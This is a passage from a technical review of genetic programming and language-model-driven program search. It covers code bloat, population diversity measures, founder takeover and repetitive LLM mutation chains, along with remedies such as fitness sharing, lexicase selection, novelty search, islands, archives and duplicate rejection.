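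A language model also allows a remedy that classical GP never had, which is to ask for shorter code, as EoH's M3 prompt does. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 30 lines in the prompt, but the model often went over it, and the best programs from their full system had 47 or 48 lines. They therefore added a rule for which programs survive, based on both score and length. A program loses points for every other program that is at least as good and no longer than it is, and it loses more the more similar their code is. Here is an invented example:

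| Program | Score | Lines | Similarity to A | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 45 | | 0 |
| B | 0.84 | 90 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.80 | 60 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.86 | 120 | 0.2 | 0 |

If only three of the four programs can be kept, B is dropped, even though it scores better than C. B does the same job as A with similar code and twice the length, while C is different. D loses no points because no shorter program matches its score, so the rule would not prevent growth in a search where every small gain comes with a lot of extra code.

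Zhang and colleagues switched off all their bloat control at once, so their experiments can't show how much of the saving came from the prompt and how much from the survival rule. The 30-line request clearly wasn't enough on its own, but it may have accounted for much of the saving. Unlike parsimony pressure, a request for short code acts on the operator that produces new programs, so it can reduce growth without making worse programs more likely to become parents.

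## How populations lose diversity and what prevents it

Late in Langdon's long runs, nearly every program in the population had a perfect score and ran much the same few hundred instructions. The programs also contained thousands of useless instructions, which differed from one program to the next. Such a population is diverse if one compares whole programs, but not if one compares their scores or the instructions they have in common.

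### Ways of counting differences

Researchers measure diversity in the programs' text, structure, behaviour or scores. For example, a population might contain six candidate formulas for the earlier target, x² + x + 1: two copies of x + 1, and one each of 1 + x, x + 2, x·x + 1 and the constant 1.

| What has to differ | Different ones among the six | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | only the two copies of x + 1 match |
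| Shape of the tree | 3 | x + 1, 1 + x and x + 2 have the same shape |
| Outputs at the 21 test points | 4 | x + 1 and 1 + x always agree |
| Score | 3 | x·x + 1 and 1 both have an error of 11.0 |

Entropy measures how the population divides into groups by score. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the population with a given score. If three of six programs have one score, two have another and one has a third, the entropy is 1.46 bits. If all six had the same score, it would be zero, and selection would choose parents at random. Edit distance overlays two program trees, counts the nodes that differ, and divides by the size of the smaller tree. The distance between x + 1 and x + 2 is 1/3, while the distance between x + 1 and 1 + x is 2/3, even though the last two behave identically.

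Gustafson (2004), in *An Analysis of Diversity in Genetic Programming*, tested whether such measures correlate with success. He ran GP 100 times on each of four problems, with 500 programs and crossover as the only operator, and correlated the diversity of the final population with its best score. The correlations below have the opposite sign from his, so a positive number means more diverse populations had better results.

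| Measure | Artificial ant | Parity of five bits | x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | A wavy formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different texts | −0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Number of different scores | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.43 | 0.06 |
| Edit distance from the best program | −0.42 | −0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

No diversity measure works on all four problems. The number of different program texts, the easiest measure to count and the most common in the literature, is almost uninformative. The strongest link is on the parity problem, where programs start out getting about half of the 32 cases right, so the first population has only three or four different scores. Selection then has few differences to act on, and runs that produce more distinct scores give it more.

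On the ant and parity problems, populations with similar trees did better. *Advanced Population Diversity Measures in Genetic Programming* (Burke, Gustafson and colleagues) had already found that successful runs settle on one structure but keep many different scores. *Diversity in Genetic Programming* (Burke, Gustafson and Kendall, 2004) also reports that populations become alike in structure while their behaviour stays varied.

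These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. A run that finds a good program early has more time to fill up with that program's relatives, so its trees would be similar even if similarity didn't help the search. In standard GP, most of the diversity loss happens near the start of a run, and *Similarity-based Analysis of Population Dynamics in Genetic Programming Performing Symbolic Regression* found that diversity then stays almost constant until the end.

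### A few founders take over

In *Analysis of genetic diversity through population history*, McPhee and Hopper labelled every node in the first population and followed the labels through 50 generations. They did this for 20 runs on each of four problems, again with 500 programs and only crossover.

On average, fewer than seven of the 500 original programs left any code in the final population. In one run on the ant problem, every node in the final population came from a single founder. The first population had about 3,100 separately labelled nodes, and about 24 of them survived, in many copies.

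The tops of the program trees lost diversity fastest. In 72 of the 80 runs, all 500 final programs had inherited their root from the same ancestor, which was on average about the 8,100th program created in the run, or around generation 16. In most of these runs, well over half of the final programs still had that ancestor's top four levels, in trees limited to ten.

Subtree crossover can hardly change the root once the population shares it. It can replace the root only by cutting there, which throws away the entire program and puts a branch of the other parent in its place. A cut one level down replaces a large part of the program, and the result is usually worse than the parent. Successful crossovers therefore happen near the leaves, and McPhee and Hopper compare the late part of a run to a blind shuffling of small branches on a fixed frame.

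They suggest two causes, hitchhiking and drift, but tested neither. Hitchhiking can occur in the problem of building the largest number from +, × and 0.5. A program with many multiplications near the top does well early and spreads. If it also has one addition in the wrong place, the addition spreads with it. In drift, the last copy of a node disappears by chance, and crossover cannot bring it back.

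Only 15 of the 80 runs found the best possible solution, and eight of those were on the easiest problem, so the convergence was mostly premature. McPhee and Hopper used tournaments of ten, which is strong selection. Weaker selection would probably have slowed the takeover. A bigger population did not help much. In five trial runs with 1,000 programs on one problem, nine founders contributed code, compared with 6.4 in the runs with 500.

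### Different texts, same program

Langdon found that all the programs in a population can reach the same score while no two have the same text. He saw this on the multiplexer problem, in the same runs he used to measure how fast programs grow.

His later and longer runs show what remains of selection at that point. In a typical run, once all 500 programs had reached a perfect score, about a third of the later generations contained only perfect programs, 28% had one faulty program and 18% had two. To fill a generation, the computer holds 1,000 tournaments of seven programs each. If x of the 500 programs are faulty, the expected number of tournaments that include at least one of them is:

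1,000 × (1 − (1 − x/500)⁷)

With one faulty program, about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments include it. In the other 986, all seven programs have the same score, and the computer picks one at random.

The working code is also nearly the same throughout the population. Langdon compared the effective instructions of every tree in generation 500 and found that they were very similar and had changed little in 100 generations. The variety is all in code that doesn't affect the output. Convergence did no harm in the populations that had already solved the problem, but in one run the population got stuck at 62 of the 64 test cases.

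### Three hundred edits with no selection

In these classical runs, selection caused much of the loss of diversity. A language model might reduce diversity even without selection, because it is much more likely to make some edits than others. *Mutation Without Variation*, by Can Gurkan, Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky, tested this. They asked a model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. They kept every valid result without scoring it.

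The programs steer an agent around a grid, in a language with 17 words. One short program could be IF(IS_WALL(LEFT), TURN_RIGHT, MOVE_FORWARD). The researchers recorded each program and its skeleton, which keeps the structure and blanks out the details. The skeleton of this program is IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION). The language has four sensor tests, three directions and four actions, so 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 192 programs share this skeleton.

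The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. For comparison, the researchers ran 150 chains with classical subtree mutation, limited to trees four levels deep. A classical chain went through about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. The paper says a typical language-model chain went through about ten skeletons, though the median in its full results is seven. Of the language-model chains, 87% had fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains produced a skeleton that had already occurred.

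The medians for each starting program show where the remaining variety came from:

| Starting program | Different programs in 300 steps | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 37 | 7 |
| Medium | 40 | 5 |
| Large | 150 | 9 |

A large program has more details to swap, so its chain contains many more texts but hardly any more structures.

**Wording** had a large effect that was hard to predict. Five instructions that asked for a slight, minor or small change each produced only four different programs from the small starting program. "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41. The researchers then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each from the medium program:

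| Instruction | Different programs (average) | Different skeletons (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications. | 269 | 140 |
| Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications. | 52 | 6 |
| Produce a program that has been slightly restructured. | 44 | 16 |
| Generate a program with a small mutation applied. | 52 | 1.7 |

Each wording gave consistent results across chains. With "exploratory", the model did about as well as random mutation on both measures. With the other three wordings, the number of different programs stopped rising after 50 to 100 steps.

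Many chains then fell into short cycles. In one, the model spent most of the 300 steps changing one program into another and back again. Some chains stayed in one small group of programs for dozens of steps, jumped to a very different group, and got stuck there as well.

**The choice of model** also affected diversity. With the same four wordings, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs and one skeleton in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs (counting the starting one) and 225 skeletons. Models that repeated themselves with one wording mostly did so with the others. The two models tested both with and without reasoning produced more varied programs with it. This comparison covers seven models with only one chain for each model and wording, 28 in total, so it is much weaker evidence than the 30 repetitions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini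 also needed a larger allowance of retries to finish its chains, and repeated corrections may add some variety.

### How much the repetition matters

Random mutation can easily produce many different programs, but this variety may be worth very little. For example, it can wrap any program p as PROGN(p, NO_OP), which runs p and then does nothing. This changes the program's text and skeleton but not its behaviour. Mutation can also add a loop that never runs because its condition requires the cell on the left to be both a wall and empty. Langdon's populations contained a lot of this kind of variety. *Mutation Without Variation* never ran its programs, so its results don't show whether the classical chain's 143 skeletons contained more useful ideas than the language model's ten.

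The skeleton count also favours an operator that makes large changes. Subtree mutation can replace most of a program in one step, while many of the 50 instructions were for small changes. Point mutation is just as standard in classical GP, but in this language it could only exchange one action, direction or sensor test for another, or AND for OR, which never changes the skeleton. A chain of 300 point mutations would therefore have a skeleton count of exactly one, worse than almost any of the language-model chains.

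The cycles are harder to excuse, because even the single skeleton in the example above has 192 programs, and a chain may see only four different ones in 300 steps. Something similar may happen in ordinary code. *Mutation Without Variation* cites an experiment by Peitek, Hess and Apel in which a model repeatedly refactored code to make it more readable. The code changed a lot at first and then settled, sometimes alternating between a few versions. Pelleriti and colleagues' finding that about 30% of added lines had been deleted earlier in the same lineage also looks like this kind of repetition.

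A real search differs from these chains in ways that probably reduce the damage. Its lineages are much shorter, with a median of six steps in the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, whereas most chains kept finding some new programs for at least 50 steps. The prompts in a real search usually contain several programs and often their scores or error messages, while the model in the chains saw only one program and a list of allowed words. Selection can also push the search out of a cycle, because a program that scores no better than its parent may never become a parent. However, a real search asks for many children of the same good parent, and if the model always makes the same few edits, most of those calls are wasted.

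### Why a model narrows without selection

Random subtree mutation draws new branches from the same distribution whatever the population contains, so without selection it does not push the population towards any particular program. With crossover alone, a population loses nodes through drift, but only slowly if it is large.

When a language model edits program A, one edit may be much more probable than any other, and the most probable edit to the resulting program may be the one that restores A. The prompt in these chains held no record of earlier programs, so the model could not detect the repetition. If it returned to the previous program 95% of the time, it would need an average of 20 calls to leave a two-program cycle.

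Putting several parents in the prompt helps only while the parents differ. Meyerson and colleagues describe their crossover as sampling from the distribution that the parents imply. If selection has filled the population with close relatives, that distribution is narrow and the children will be similar too. The narrowing of the population and the narrowing of the distribution can therefore reinforce each other.

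Preferences like these could also affect separate searches in the same way. *Mutation Without Variation* cites an analysis of LLaMEA in which independent runs tended to reach similar structures. It also cites *Digital Red Queen*, a system that evolves competing programs for a battle game. Those programs came to behave alike while their texts stayed different, the reverse of what happened in the chains.

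### Fitness sharing

Most remedies in the older literature change how programs are selected. Fitness sharing divides a program's score by the number of similar programs in the population. Suppose a population of 140 contains programs of type A, which score 10, and type B, which score 4. Under ordinary fitness-proportionate selection, A soon takes over. With sharing, the two types have equal scores when 10 divided by the number of As equals 4 divided by the number of Bs, so B survives and the population settles at about 100 As and 40 Bs.

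Sharing credit among similar programs requires a definition of similarity, and Gustafson's survey of earlier work describes two. McKay shared credit among programs with the same performance, which kept populations diverse and improved results on the multiplexer and a list-processing problem, even with smaller populations. Ekárt and Németh used the distance between program trees to measure similarity on formula-fitting problems. Their first version helped control program size but did not improve accuracy. A later version that adjusted diversity during the run did improve accuracy. On this evidence, performance is the better basis for sharing, and it also avoids rewarding programs for differences in useless code.

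FunSearch's clusters work much like fitness sharing, since all programs with identical scores share one cluster's chance of selection. ShinkaEvolve instead penalizes parents that already have many children, so near copies of an overused parent escape the penalty until they have children of their own.

### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection compares programs on one test case at a time instead of adding up their errors. To choose a parent, the computer puts the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. If several remain, it keeps those that do best on the second, and so on until one program is left. If the cases run out first, it picks one of the remaining programs at random. It uses a new order for every parent.

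We can calculate the exact chances for the four formulas from the start of the report. The tournament figures are for tournaments of two.

| Program | Total error | Chance in a tournament | Chance under lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 7.7 | 44% | 78% |
| x·x + 1 | 11.0 | 31% | 0% |
| 2 | 17.98 | 19% | 22% |
| x | 28.7 | 6% | 0% |

The constant 2 is a poor approximation overall, but it is the closest of the four at the points from 0.6 to 0.9. Lexicase selects the constant whenever one of these points comes up early enough. This protects specialists, which is useful if different programs have solved different parts of a task.

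Lexicase selection does not protect a program that is second best everywhere. The formula x + 1 is at least as close to the target as x·x + 1 at all 21 points, so x·x + 1 can never become a parent, even though it contains the squared term that the solution needs. In this tiny population, tournament selection keeps more variety than lexicase.

The results on real benchmarks are much more favourable. Lexicase produced large gains for PushGP, and a similar rule did the same for GEPA. Both systems had many test cases. In a task like circle packing, the evaluator returns a single number, so lexicase always picks the best program.

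### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search chooses parents without using the score. It describes each program's behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates where a robot ends up, and measures its average distance from the most similar behaviours in the population and in an archive of past ones. The programs with the greatest distance become parents.

We can measure the novelty of the four formulas by treating each one's outputs at the 21 points as its behaviour, adding up the gaps between two formulas' outputs to get the distance between them, and averaging each formula's distance to its two nearest neighbours. The least novel formula is x·x + 1, at 12.2. The most novel is x, at 24.9, even though it is the worst of the four, and a formula such as x + 1,000 would score far higher on novelty. Novelty search therefore needs a task in which only a limited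 range of behaviours is possible, or in which doing something new usually means learning something useful.

In a maze, a score for closeness to the exit can lead a robot into a dead end, but a robot that keeps reaching new places has to learn to get around the walls. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley tried novelty search, which rewards new behavior instead of a higher score, in genetic programming (GP) on a deceptive maze and on the artificial ant problem. It did better than GP guided by the score and produced smaller programs.

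A language model can receive the same request in words, as in EoH's prompt for a heuristic as different as possible from five parents. On its own, that prompt gave mixed results. A model may also respond with new text that has a familiar structure, and in the chains described above, instructions to change the structure gave very uneven results.

### Islands and restarts

An island model delays a takeover by limiting how far a successful program can spread. McPhee and Hopper expected each island to settle on its own root structure. Migrants would then have a different root and a competitive score, so they could survive long enough to exchange useful code. They did not test this. Gustafson proposed an island model that moves dissimilar programs to separate islands, where they don't compete with the majority.

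McPhee and Hopper were more doubtful about an older idea of Koza's, periodically deleting much of the population and refilling it with random programs. The new programs would immediately raise any measure of diversity, but they would score so much worse than evolved programs that selection would soon remove them. FunSearch avoids this problem by restarting an emptied island from a good program on another island, but each reset halves the number of separate lines of descent.

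Islands help preserve diversity because chance leads isolated populations in different directions, as it did in the model by Whitley and colleagues. If a language model generates the variation and tends to produce certain structures, all the islands may drift towards those. Independent LLaMEA runs are in effect islands that never exchange programs, and their similar endings suggest that this can happen. Beck and colleagues found no benefit from separate subpopulations on the Erdős problem, though they chose that problem because it needs few steps.

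Islands also can't help against a misleading evaluator. Cruz-Benito and colleagues divided their search for quantum codes among four to six islands, with migration every 12 to 25 iterations, but the search still converged on a family of codes that can't correct a single error. Every island used the same evaluator, so that family scored equally well on all of them.

### Archives

An archive such as MAP-Elites keeps a program with an unusual combination of traits even if its score is poor. This protects diversity more strongly than islands do, but only in the traits that the designer picked.

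The quantum-code search shows how that choice can go wrong. In most of its campaigns, the archive sorted programs by how many grid sizes they found high-capacity codes for, and by how many such codes they found in total. The aim was to keep programs that work on many sizes. But the useless family can reach any capacity, so programs that generated it would have done well on both traits. Neither trait measured error correction, so the archive did not reserve places for programs that were good at it. The search escaped the family mainly through better checks. An exact calculation exposed the bad codes, a filter rejected implausible estimates, and the model moved away from the family after it began to receive low scores. For a later campaign, the researchers switched to traits that describe the mathematical form of the codes.

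The best evidence that an archive can keep a language-model search diverse comes from Lehman and colleagues' experiments with walking robots. Their searches filled nearly the whole archive grid from most starting programs, with over a million attempts per run. The grid sorted programs by the robots they built. A full grid would be weaker evidence of diversity if it sorted programs by traits of their text, as RankEvolve's does.

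The archive can only store what the operator produces, but it does change the model's input. Each new prompt starts from a randomly chosen cell, so a chain of edits that has begun to repeat itself usually ends soon. For a model strongly biased toward certain outputs, these restarts may be as valuable as the diversity of the archive itself.

### Rejecting near-duplicates

If a model often produces repeats, the system can discard them before testing. How much testing this saves depends on what the system compares to identify repeats.

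- **The parent only.** This catches edits that change nothing. It misses the two-program cycle, in which every child differs from its parent and matches its grandparent.
- **The text of all earlier programs.** This breaks the cycle. But in the chains that averaged 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons, nearly every new program differed only in details, and an exact comparison would accept all of them.
- **The similarity of the text.** ShinkaEvolve's check for near copies could catch swapped details, but a small edit to the text can also be the one that matters.
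- **The outputs.** Classical semantic operators reject a child whose outputs match its parent's. This ignores useless code entirely, but the system has to run the program first, which is often the expensive part.

Rejecting repeated programs saves testing time but doesn't make the model's output more varied. When the instruction asked for "minor but meaningful" changes, 300 calls produced 52 different programs, and new programs were even rarer later in a chain. Rejection is worthwhile when a test takes hours and a call costs a fraction of a cent. When the test is very quick, as in bin packing, rejection saves little, and the user still pays for the repeated calls. ThetaEvolve goes further by penalizing repeats during training, which makes the model less likely to produce them.

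The system can also return a rejected program to the model with the reason for the rejection. In the chains, it did this for invalid programs, and it could do the same for repeated ones. This would give the model the memory of earlier programs that the chains lacked.

### Mixing models

Models differ greatly in how they repeat themselves, so using several in one search is an obvious remedy. When one model keeps changing a program back and forth, another may change it in a new way. *Code Evolution Graphs* also found that the kind of code that scores well differs between models.

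Some results support mixing models, such as the AlphaEvolve runs that did better with a weak model included. But the chains suggest a limit. If one model sticks to a single skeleton, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, calls to it add almost no new structures. ShinkaEvolve addresses this by favoring the more successful models, but that also reduces the mixture, and a model that rarely improves a program may still be the one that gets a stalled search moving again.

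Before the real search, a designer can test which models and instructions keep producing new programs. *Mutation Without Variation* recommends running a chain of edits without selection, which takes 300 model calls and no evaluations. Counting new programs alone can reward useless variety, so it would make sense to also run the programs on a few inputs and count how many behave differently.
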